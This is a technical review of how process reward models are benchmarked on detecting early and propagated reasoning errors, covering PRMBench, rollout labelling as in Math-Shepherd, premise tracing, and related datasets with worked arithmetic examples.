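Published PRM scores on PRMBench have risen only slightly since early 2025. Pala and colleagues reached 67.7 in May 2025 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 65.5 for the Qwen PRM of the same size. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* reports a score about 22% higher, in relative terms, than that of a PRM trained on rollout labels. Newer papers such as *SPRM* (2026) still use the benchmark.

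PRMBench draws on both the training and test sets of PRM800K, so it overlaps with the training data of some PRMs. For this reason, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes PRMs trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison. But the overlap doesn't guarantee a high score. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran PRMBench for their paper *MedPRMBench*, a Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K scored 58.3, well below the 65.5 of Qwen's main PRM.

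MedPRMBench, which covers medical reasoning, is the most recent large test of general models on planted errors. Language models planted 14 kinds of clinical error in correct solutions, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one item, step 5 of the edited solution contains a made-up blood-test result, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it, but the final diagnosis is still correct. Across the benchmark, the first error comes early, at step 3.2 of 9.6 on average, and about a third of the steps are wrong.

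GPT-5.4 had the highest score among the prompted critics, 75.4, and flagged 83.0% of first errors. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7 and flagged 83.4%. Strong critics can therefore catch a planted error even when it comes early. Unlike the lenient PRMs in the original PRMBench tests, these two models tend to flag too much. GPT-5.4 rejected about a quarter of the correct steps in faulty solutions, and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected nearly a third.

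Zheng and colleagues also trained a PRM on planted medical errors. On new items of the same type, it flagged 92.3% of first errors and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of correct solutions. On PRMBench it scored 64.3, close to the better mathematical PRMs, but flagged 24.7% of the wrong steps. Good results on one set of planted errors don't fully carry over to another, so they may not carry over to natural errors either. The researchers list the lack of natural errors as a limitation.

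Even on its own benchmark, the PRM caught only 53.4% of the errors made by omitting a necessary step, compared with 97.5% of altered quantities. This matters because many early mistakes are omissions, such as a condition the solver never considers.

### Early and late errors

*PRMBench* plots the share of wrong steps that models catch at each position from step 2 to step 11. From this plot, it concludes that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval do better on later errors, while proprietary critics don't. Taken at face value, this means PRMs are weakest on the early mistakes that do the most harm in guided search.

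A PRM that reads from left to right scores each step without seeing later ones, so later steps can't explain why it misses an early mistake. The text before the mistake might, because it gives the PRM less to compare at step 2 than at step 10, when a solution usually contains several correct results that a wrong step might contradict, as 12,500 contradicts 1,250 in the lire problem. Critic models receive the whole solution at once, so they can also detect when a later step disagrees with an early one. This could explain why they do about equally well at every position, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

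A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o planted kinds of error that are easier to catch later in the solutions. The next table orders the eight kinds by the average position of the first error and shows the share of wrong steps that four models flagged.

| Kind of error | Average position of first error | Math-Shepherd | ReasonEval-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 4.9 | 58.6% | 13.6% | 22.8% | 66.2% |
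| Missing condition | 6.2 | 54.5% | 15.4% | 24.1% | 34.7% |
| Rule from another setting | 6.8 | 60.5% | 23.8% | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| Redundancy | 7.8 | 43.7% | 25.1% | 5.4% | 70.4% |
| Factual error | 8.0 | 68.0% | 23.7% | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Subtle change | 8.3 | 62.8% | 16.9% | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| Contradiction between steps | 9.1 | 68.6% | 29.4% | 54.5% | 74.3% |
| Confidently worded error | 11.4 | 75.1% | 29.0% | 64.1% | 56.5% |

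The PRMs do best on confidently worded errors and contradictions, which come late in solutions, and poorly on circular arguments and missing conditions, which come early. The rank correlation between an error category's average position and the share of wrong steps flagged is 0.81 for Math-Shepherd, 0.76 for ReasonEval-7B, 0.40 and 0.48 for the two Gemini models in the study, and 0.02 for GPT-4o. Even if position itself had no effect, differences between the kinds of error could therefore make the share flagged rise clearly at later steps for PRMs, and rise less or not at all for the proprietary models.

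These figures don't rule out a real position effect. Confidently worded errors may be easy to catch partly because they come late. The plot also stops at step 11, which excludes many of these errors and limits how much they could contribute to the rise. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare positions within each kind of error or, better, plant the same error at several positions in the same solution. PRMBench does neither, so its results are consistent with PRMs being worse at catching early mistakes but don't establish it.

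### Whether the later steps build on the mistake

A planted error resembles a natural one only if later steps build on it. In PRMBench, the average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are labelled wrong, and the first error comes at step 7.8. Only about one of the five or six steps after that is labelled wrong, so most of them appear not to build on the mistake.

The labels may also miss some steps that rely on an error. Under the editing prompt, GPT-4o should list as wrong only the steps it changed. If it plants an error and leaves a later step untouched, that later step is labeled right even if it relies on the error. In the published examples, though, the edited solutions do carry their errors forward. One problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0, so x² = x + 1. The edited solution substitutes x² = x − 1 instead. Its next and final step correctly simplifies the result to 0, but the true answer is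 2.

Labels for steps of this kind are not always consistent. In one 16-step item, the solver needs a product of two sines but starts using the formula for their sum at step 8. Step 9 states that formula correctly but is still labeled "wrong", presumably because it belongs to a mistaken approach. This label reflects more than whether the step itself is correct, while the overall counts suggest that many other items have no such chain of wrong steps.

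This limits what PRMBench can show about early mistakes. When the later steps don't carry the error forward, as when 48 − 8 = 40 follows a planted 58 in the pens problem, a PRM can react to the contradiction alone. It may even give the second step a low score for disagreeing with the first, although the second step uses the right number. Neither response shows how the PRM would score a step that does carry the error forward, such as 58 − 8 = 50.

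Chan and colleagues dealt with this problem in their benchmark for images and text. After planting an error, they had the later steps rewritten to follow from it, and human annotators checked that the error fitted into the solution. They also planted nine kinds of error in solutions to the same 907 questions, so differences between the kinds can't come from different questions.

Their main measure requires a model to flag every wrong step and nothing else. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did this in 34% of cases and GPT-4o in 27%. Two PRMs built for images and text reached 16% and 14%, even though the researchers told them how many steps to flag. Many models found some of the wrong steps, with precision and recall of around 60%, but seldom all of them. The study has no version in which the later steps stay unchanged, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from carrying the error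 forward.

### Errors in planning and in deduction

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) groups its planted errors by what the faulty step is meant to do. The six categories are restating the problem (transformation), dividing it into parts (decomposition), collecting relevant facts (regather), drawing a conclusion (deduction), checking earlier work (verification) and combining results (integration). The benchmark has 2,995 faulty solutions, which cover all six categories and 20 kinds of error.

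To get suitable solutions, the researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to mark each step with its pattern. They kept its solutions only if the final answer was right and GPT-4o approved every step. GPT-4o then planted the errors, with instructions to make the solution end in a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered the results and agreed with human annotators 93.3% of the time on a tenth of the data.

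The instruction to reach a wrong answer seems to have made the errors spread further than in PRMBench. Socratic-PRMBench solutions average 8.7 steps, with the first error at step 4.7 and 3.0 wrong steps in total. About half the steps after the first error are therefore wrong, compared with about a fifth in PRMBench.

One of the paper's examples resembles the pens problem. Step 2 of a solution to a differential equation sets out a plan that leaves out substituting a known point to find the constant C. The later steps leave C undetermined, and the final answer is wrong. A PRM flagged a deduction at step 5 but accepted the faulty plan at step 2 that caused the error.

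The scores show a similar pattern across the benchmark. Each figure below is the average PRMScore over the kinds of error in that group.

| Pattern | Average position of first error | Average wrong steps | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Math-Shepherd | o3-mini (critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 1.5 | 4.2 of 8.5 | 60 | 53 | 65 |
| Decomposition | 3.0 | 3.3 of 8.7 | 57 | 58 | 65 |
| Regather | 3.1 | 2.9 of 8.6 | 59 | 58 | 67 |
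| Deduction | 5.4 | 3.0 of 8.5 | 71 | 66 | 79 |
| Verification | 6.9 | 3.8 of 10.8 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Integration | 7.2 | 2.0 of 8.5 | 79 | 67 | 81 |

All three models do worse on the patterns that come early. The gap is largest for the Qwen PRM, but o3-mini also has one, whereas the proprietary critics in PRMBench had little or none. Li and colleagues attribute the PRMs' weakness to training data with too few examples of planning and restating. That is plausible, but the effects of position and pattern are even harder to separate here than in PRMBench, because solvers naturally restate the problem at the beginning and combine results at the end.

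Part of the gap comes from the measure itself. A model that approves every step scores about 34 in the transformation group, where nearly half the steps are wrong, and about 43 in the integration group, where fewer than a quarter are. A PRM that is equally lenient everywhere therefore scores lower on early errors. This could explain a good part of the Qwen PRM's 19-point difference between transformation and integration, but not all of it.

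A PRM can also score low on an early pattern even if it catches the first error. In the transformation group, about three of the four wrong steps come after that error, so a PRM that flags the faulty restatement but accepts the steps that validly follow from it would score low.

### Late detection

Li and colleagues also compare where the wrong steps are with where models flag errors. On the whole, the steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and o3-mini flag come later in the solutions than the wrong steps do, which the researchers interpret as a delay in detecting early errors. Math-Shepherd's flags tend to come early because it often rejects correct early steps.

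The comparison doesn't establish a "delay" in detection, because it pools all the solutions and so doesn't show what happened after a particular mistake. Suppose one solution has an error at step 2 and another has one at step 7, and a PRM misses the first but catches the second. Its only flag is at step 7, which is later than the average wrong step, even though it detected nothing late. In best-of-N selection, missing an early error would be worse than flagging it late, because a late flag can still lower the solution's score. Distinguishing missed errors from late flags requires tracking each solution from its first error to the first flag after it.

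The sine problem in *PRMBench* is one case where that is possible. The solver's mistake begins at step 8, but Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B both gave that step 0.74, and their scores fell below one half only several steps later. Math-Shepherd's fell to 0.36 at step 15, and ReasonEval-7B's fell just below one half at step 12. ReasonEval-7B had also wrongly rejected step 4, so a search that relied on it might have dropped the solution before the real mistake.

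On Li and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 90.8% of correct steps but flagged only 42.9% of wrong ones. Math-Shepherd flagged 56.0% of wrong steps but also rejected more than a quarter of correct ones. A separate test in *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also found that the Qwen PRM tended to miss errors and Math-Shepherd tended to raise false alarms.

Whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm depends on how developers use the scores. In guided search, missing an early error wastes compute, while an early false alarm can make the search abandon a correct solution. Li and colleagues conclude that a PRM has to detect errors early without raising too many false alarms. Math-Shepherd's early false alarms may come from its rollout labels, which can be low for correct early steps on hard problems.

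### Wrong steps before or after correct reasoning

*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares early and late errors more directly, though its judge is a general language model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers added wrong steps before or after short chains of clinical reasoning. Qwen3-8B then rated each chain for coherence, evidence, made-up claims and other qualities, and a formula combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Late errors lowered the score more, with chains averaging 0.477 when the wrong steps came at the end and 0.540 when they came at the beginning.

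The researchers suggest that a judge may give more weight to the last steps, or that a bad ending undermines the conclusion. Either could be true, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when later reasoning depends on an early mistake. When the wrong steps come first, the original chain follows unchanged and still reaches its own conclusion. In the pens problem, this would be like writing 4 × 12 = 58 and then giving the whole correct solution from the beginning. Unsurprisingly, such an error affects the judgment less than one placed after the conclusion.

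Zhu and colleagues also found that the judge was far more sensitive to text that didn't belong than to wrong numbers or missing steps, which can leave the reasoning looking coherent. When they inserted irrelevant steps or replaced steps with reasoning from another question, the quality score fell by 27% to 51%. It fell by only 4% to 7% when they multiplied numbers in the chain by a random factor between 2 and 10, or removed key steps.

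The researchers also grouped about 87,000 of their chains by quality. One group, 12.4% of the total, had an average quality score of 0.94, but its conclusions mostly did not match the reference answers. These chains contained many more unsupported medical claims than those in the best group, but the judge rated them almost as highly.

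## Tracing premises: valid steps that rest on a wrong one

Whether a later step inherits an early mistake depends on which earlier steps it uses. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models identify these premises for every step of a solution. They introduced the term "accumulation error" for a valid step that rests on a wrong one, and measured these errors separately. Earlier work had mostly discarded everything after the first mistake.

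### How the method works

The steps that a given step relies on are its premises, which Mukherjee and colleagues define as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The question counts as step 0. The method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the question and the solution so far, and lists the premises of the next step.
2. The model checks that step for calculation errors by itself, then for logical errors against its premises alone. The prompt tells it to assume that the premises are correct.
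3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but has a wrong premise, the program marks it as an accumulation error.

If every stage works perfectly, the faulty pens solution gets these verdicts:

| Step | Premises | Valid given its premises? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 12 = 58 | Question | No | Native error (the step's own mistake) |
| 2. 58 − 8 = 50 | Question, step 1 | Yes | Accumulation error |
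| 3. 50 ÷ 5 = 10 | Question, step 2 | Yes | Accumulation error |

Step 3 depends on the mistake in step 1 only through step 2, so an accumulation error must also count as a wrong premise for the steps that use it. A later step that used only the question, such as a remark that 8 pens are two-thirds of a box, would still be correct.

The third stage relies on the second stage's judgments and cannot correct them. If the model accepts 4 × 12 = 58, all three steps are labeled correct. If it wrongly rejects a correct first step, every step that builds on it is labeled an accumulation error.

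### Finding the premises

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset of 607 solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. Of these, 203 have a right answer, 214 have a wrong one, and 190 were correct until GPT-4o inserted an error and changed the later steps to follow from it. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five.

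Of the 1,505 wrong steps in the dataset, 741 are accumulation errors. A benchmark that stops at the first mistake would leave out at least 49% of the wrong steps.

The larger models found most of the premises. Llama-3.1-70B listed 97.6% of them on GSM8K and 96.8% on MATH, while GPT-4o listed 94.4% and 89.8%. Qwen2.5-7B listed only about 60%. The models also listed premises that a step didn't need, which made up about 30% of all the premises Llama-3.1-70B listed on MATH. Including an unneeded premise does less harm than leaving out a needed one, which can make a step impossible to verify.

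Asking about each pair of steps separately takes more computation. It also made the lists less precise, because models tended to include indirect premises. This would be like listing step 1 as a premise of step 3 in the pens solution.

### Checking steps with and without the links

For comparison, the same models judged each step after reading the whole preceding text. The table shows the share of steps they put in the right category (correct, native error or accumulation error), averaged over solutions.

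| Model | GSM8K, whole text | GSM8K, premises only | MATH, whole text | MATH, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 60.2% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.4% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.1% | 80.6% | 67.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 79.8% | 66.5% | 76.5% |

The three larger models gained between 6 and 17 points. The smallest got worse on MATH because it began to reject correct work. Its accuracy on MATH solutions with right answers fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, perhaps partly because wrongly flagging one step also led it to flag the steps that depended on it.

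Giving the models the labelled premises instead of the ones they had identified themselves made little difference, so checking the steps is evidently harder than identifying their premises.

Mukherjee and colleagues also split the results by type of step for GSM8K solutions with wrong answers:

| Type of step | Llama-3.1-70B, whole text | Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole text | GPT-4o, premises only |
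|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

Without premise links, the models identified only about one accumulation error in eight. This probably understates what they can do. The prompt offered "accumulation error" as a verdict but also included the instruction "Focus ONLY on whether the current step is valid". By that standard, the step 58 − 8 = 50 is correct. A model would also have received no credit for labelling the step a calculation error, even though it had flagged the step as wrong.

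With premise links, the program identifies accumulation errors, so most of the large gain in the last row comes from the program rather than the model. The smaller gain on native errors matters more for catching early mistakes, because every accumulation error begins with a native error. Even with the links, GPT-4o missed or misclassified 45% of native errors.

The models did much better on planted errors than on natural ones. With premise links, GPT-4o classified 86.7% of steps correctly in the GSM8K solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in those where Llama-3.1-8B made its own errors. The later steps carried the planted errors forward, so contradictions between steps can't easily explain the gap. Part of the gap could still come from the mix of correct and wrong steps, since solutions with fewer wrong steps are easier to classify.

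These tests used general models as critics, not PRMs. A PRM that reads the whole prefix has similar context to the critics that read the whole text, but the percentages don't apply to it.

### Leaving the wrong step out

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, a method that checks each step only against earlier steps that already seem sound. ARES tends to drop the 58 and check whether the next step still follows, rather than assume that 58 is right and mark the consequences afterwards.

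A checker's scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so ARES repeats the test many times and keeps each earlier step with a probability equal to its score. Suppose the checker gives step 1, 4 × 12 = 58, a score of 0.3. In 30% of the trials, step 1 is kept, and step 2, 58 − 8 = 50, follows from it. In the other 70%, step 1 is dropped, and nothing supports the 58 in step 2. Step 2 therefore scores about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, and so does step 3. If the checker wrongly gives step 1 a score of 0.9, the later steps also score about 0.9.

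The "guarantee" in the title applies to the sampling. For a ten-step solution, 265 trials per step are enough to keep every score within 0.1 of its exact value with 90% probability. The guarantee does not cover whether the checker judges the steps correctly.

You et al. tested ARES on artificial chains of rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". They removed one rule, so the step that used it and every step after it were unsound. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, ARES reached an F1 score of 90.3, averaged over sound and unsound steps. The same model scored 49.1 when it judged each step against everything before it, because it accepted steps that followed from an unsound one.

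They also used a PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, as the checker. On ten-step chains, it scored 59.4 by itself and 73.3 with ARES, but it scored 71.5 when it judged each step separately against all the earlier ones, sound or not. Most of the gain therefore came from how the researchers presented the steps to the PRM rather than from leaving out the unsound ones. On PRMBench, ARES didn't improve on the PRM alone (73.6 against 74.9). You and colleagues note that errors spread less in such datasets and that the labels don't always record the spread.

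### Which later steps count as wrong

Researchers still disagree about how to label the steps after a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, try to detect mistakes from a language model's internal activity. They keep only the steps up to the first error because they needed clean labels for training. In one of their examples, the model had to evaluate "not (False or True)", which is False. It dropped the brackets and evaluated "not False or True", which is True. Each later step correctly evaluates this wrong expression.

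Four of the researchers labelled about 700 steps from logic and arithmetic problems. They agreed 87.3% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about steps after a first error. Those disagreements support leaving such steps out, but leaving them out makes it impossible to measure how a checker treats them.

Jia and colleagues make the opposite choice for a similar reason. They consider the correctness of a single step ill-defined once it builds on an earlier error, so they label whole prefixes and count every later prefix as wrong.

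*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, takes a middle course. A step counts as correct if it only restates an earlier mistake, but wrong if it uses the mistake to draw a conclusion or rule out an answer. If a model reports a dog's bark that isn't in the recording and later picks an answer because of it, both steps are wrong, and the later one gets the same error type as the first. The aim is to distinguish where an error starts from where it spreads, while still penalising steps that act on it.

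*AgentProcessBench* marks every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. This rule is meant to avoid rewarding work built on a failure.

To compare the rules, suppose the faulty pens solution has two extra steps:

1. 4 × 12 = 58.
2. So there are 58 pens at the start.
3. 58 − 8 = 50.
4. The remaining pens go to 5 people.
5. 50 ÷ 5 = 10.

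PRM A gives a low score only to step 1. PRM B gives all five steps a low score.

| Labelling rule | Steps labelled wrong | PRM A: missed errors | PRM B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step by itself | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Stop at the first error | 1 (the rest have no label) | 0 | 0 |
| Reject steps that use the error, accept restatements | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Reject every step with a wrong premise | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 1 |
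| Reject everything after the error | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0 |

PRM A catches the early mistake immediately, but the share of wrong steps it flags ranges from 20% to 100%, depending on the rule for which steps count as wrong. A low detection rate over all wrong steps therefore doesn't show that a PRM misses early mistakes, so evaluations need to report the score for the first error separately.

Even the position of the first error can depend on the annotation rule. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics problems, records the first false step, whether or not it caused the wrong answer. Under AudioProcessBench's annotation prompt, a false claim is an error only if the final answer contains it or depends on it. If the pens solution opened with a false remark that everyone will get fewer than five pens, and never used it, the first error would be that remark under the first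 rule and the multiplication under the second.

*AgentProcessBench* offers some evidence on which rule produces more useful judgements. Language models judged the steps of eight attempts at each of a set of web-research tasks, and their judgements were used to select one attempt per task. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking selected a successful attempt for 64.2% of tasks when told to carry errors forward and 50.9% when told to judge each step independently. With the same change, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. The paper concludes that carrying errors forward helps if the judge can follow them reliably. The percentages fit a test of only 53 tasks, which would make the differences seven, three and two tasks.

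### Reward models that use links between steps

Some recent PRMs consider how steps relate, often using only their order. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents a PRM whose score dropped at the first error and stayed low afterwards in two illustrative cases. The researchers warn that a rival PRM can give high scores after a fatal error. Gan and colleagues object that conventional PRMs classify each step without modelling how each prefix depends on the previous one. Their own PRM models the transitions between prefixes.

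*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds the links between steps and their premises into the training data. It pairs correct chains of deductions with faulty versions in which, for example, a step lacks a prerequisite or the reasoning is circular. A language model then rewrites the steps in ordinary English, avoiding words such as "unsupported" that would give the error away. This training targets a known weakness of PRMs, which did poorly on missing conditions and circular arguments in PRMBench.

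Other researchers score the shape of the reasoning. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) turns each solution into a graph that links every step to the earlier steps it uses, then uses these graphs to compare solutions and train a reward model. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) includes graph measures in the reward for reinforcement learning, one of which favours reasoning with fewer disconnected parts. That measure alone wouldn't catch 4 × 12 = 58, because the faulty pens solution is as well connected as the correct one.

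## Math-Shepherd and its successors: step labels taken from final answers

A PRM can only learn to flag early mistakes if its training labels mark them as wrong. Human labels do this, but they are expensive, so many developers derive labels from final answers instead. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, which defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. A wrong step can also have that potential, especially near the start of a solution, when later steps can still correct the mistake.

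### How rollout labels work

A rollout label depends on how often a language model (the "completer") reaches the right answer when it finishes the solution K times from a given step. The label can be soft or hard:

soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose K is 8 and the completer continues the pens solution from 4 × 12 = 58. If three of the eight continuations notice the slip and recover, the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. Recovery probably becomes rarer as the solution goes on, so the labels for all three steps might look like this:

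| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 58 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 58 − 8 = 50 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 50 ÷ 5 = 10, given as the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels place the first error at step 3, two steps late. A PRM that learned them perfectly would accept the multiplication and reject the answer.

Rollout labels can also be too low for correct steps. In the cosine problem from ProcessBench, the solver correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then gets a required rule wrong. If the completer makes the same mistake in seven of eight continuations, the correct reduction gets a soft label of 0.125. If it makes the mistake in all eight, the hard label is 0, which trains the PRM to score a correct step as wrong.

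Running more continuations doesn't solve the problem. If each one has a probability q of reaching the right answer, the chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ for K continuations. For a wrong step with q = 0.05, that chance is 19% with 4 continuations, 34% with 8 and 96% with 64. Extra continuations make a correct step before a hard passage more likely to get a label of 1, but they do the same for a wrong step with the same q. A soft label becomes more precise with more continuations, but it still measures q, which can be the same for a right step and a wrong one.

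### What Math-Shepherd achieved

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using a 7-billion-parameter completer to generate eight continuations per step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels. When it chose among 256 LLaMA2-70B solutions per problem, it was right on 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote.

The PRM also worked as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training with it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an ORM gave 81.8% and 31.3%. Before the PRM training, the PRM was better than a majority vote at choosing among the model's MATH solutions, but afterward it was worse (41.1% against 42.3%). The researchers suspect that their PRM was too weak to supervise the stronger model.

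Wang and colleagues checked the labels by annotating 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels matched the annotations 86% of the time with four continuations per step. Agreement was lower with more continuations, which they attribute to wrong steps being labeled as correct. The 86% figure comes from a 70-billion-parameter completer on grade-school problems. The training labels came from a much smaller completer and partly from harder problems, so they may be less accurate.

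One of their examples bears directly on early mistakes. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven, and the solver has to find the 13th term. The PRM and the ORM preferred different solutions:

| | Solution the PRM chose | Solution the ORM chose |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first six terms (step 2) | 108 + 30d | 90 + 15d |
| PRM's score for step 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
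| PRM's score for step 6 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Final answer | −18 (right) | −8 (wrong) |

The paper presents this as a success because the PRM chose the right answer, but the correct sum is 108 + 15d, so step 2 is wrong in both solutions. The mistake in the first solution is harmless if the solver adds the same surplus to the sum of seven terms, because the two surpluses cancel. With a cut-off of one half, the PRM misses both early mistakes, and the first low score shown for the wrong solution comes at step 6. That low score is enough to choose the right answer, but a search that dropped steps scoring below one half would have kept the faulty step 2.

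### Rollouts compared with judges and people

The study by Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team grew out of a disappointing attempt to use this method at a larger scale. They collected about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each and ran eight continuations from every step. The resulting PRMs averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, whether trained on soft or hard labels, while a PRM trained on the much smaller PRM800K scored 56.5.

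The team then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. The best-of-8 column shows how often each PRM chose a correct answer, averaged over seven problem sets.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
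| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Language-model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. Training on the judge's labels nearly doubled the share of Omni-MATH errors that the PRM located. It also almost eliminated the PRM's rejections of correct solutions, as one would expect if rollouts often give low labels to correct steps on hard problems. On GSM8K, where the completer seldom fails, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts had the highest F1 of the four. The human labels belong to different solutions, so their lead could partly reflect those solutions rather than the labels.

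In best-of-8, all four PRMs did slightly worse than a majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time. The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors but only third at choosing answers. But the differences in answer selection were small, and the team scored each answer by multiplying its step scores, a method they found unsuitable for PRMs trained on rollouts.

### The drift towards judging the answer

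Zhang and colleagues think best-of-N tests are part of the reason some PRMs score the answer rather than the steps. When a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, a PRM can lose a point in best-of-N by rejecting the solution and gain one by missing the error. Developers who use this test to select PRMs will therefore tend to favour those that accept wrong steps.

ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the wrong step in 1.2% of them, and the same model trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%. Rollout labels are weakest on these solutions because a completer that continues from the wrong step is likely to reach the right answer, as the original solver did, and the step then gets a hard label of 1.

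Rollouts could also explain why some PRMs give their lowest score to the final step, since rollout labels reach 0 only there. But they can't be the whole explanation, because two of the four PRMs in which Zhang and colleagues found this pattern most often, the EurusPRM models, were trained on whole-solution labels without rollouts.

### The consensus filter

To improve the rollout labels, the team had a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge every solution step by step. They kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A PRM trained on the remaining solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

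Soft and hard labels performed about equally well on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving correct steps soft labels below 1 blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps. They also tried requiring more than one successful continuation before labeling a step correct, and the results got worse as they raised the number required.

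The team released two PRMs trained with hard labels and the filter. These are the Qwen PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters, which scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. The judge scored 61.2 as a critic, so even the smaller PRM outperformed the model that had filtered its data. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps, the smaller PRM located 56.0% of the errors. Both PRMs also beat the majority vote in best-of-8, with 67.6% and 69.3%.

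The filter discards doubtful solutions rather than correcting their labels. In the pens example, the rollouts place the error at step 3 and a good judge would place it at step 1, so the filter would drop the solution. Early mistakes that a completer can easily recover from may therefore be rare in the filtered data. The study doesn't report which errors the filter removed.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

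Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested both Qwen PRMs and GenPRM-7B on a different kind of flaw. Their dataset, VAIR (short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning"), has 1,001 items built from correct solutions to GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench problems. Each item keeps the right answer but has one of four flaws, illustrated here with the pens problem:

- **Missing premise:** the question no longer mentions giving away 8 pens, but the solution still subtracts them.
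- **Missing reasoning:** the solution goes from 4 × 12 = 48 straight to 40 ÷ 5 = 8.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** the steps are in a random order.
- **Circular reasoning:** Gemini 3 Flash writes a solution that merely asserts the answer in learned-sounding language.

The researchers counted a solution as rejected by a Qwen PRM if any step scored below 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 67.8% of the VAIR items, compared with 93.8% of solutions where both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with missing reasoning. The three PRMs in the study and one model that scores whole solutions each caught between 18% and 49% of the solutions with missing reasoning.

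Sun and colleagues describe 49% as close to chance, but the PRM rejected fully correct solutions less often (20.7%), so it did respond to the gaps, though unreliably. On a set of grade-school items, people judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly overall but were near chance on those with missing reasoning. The best general model in the study, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4% of all VAIR items.

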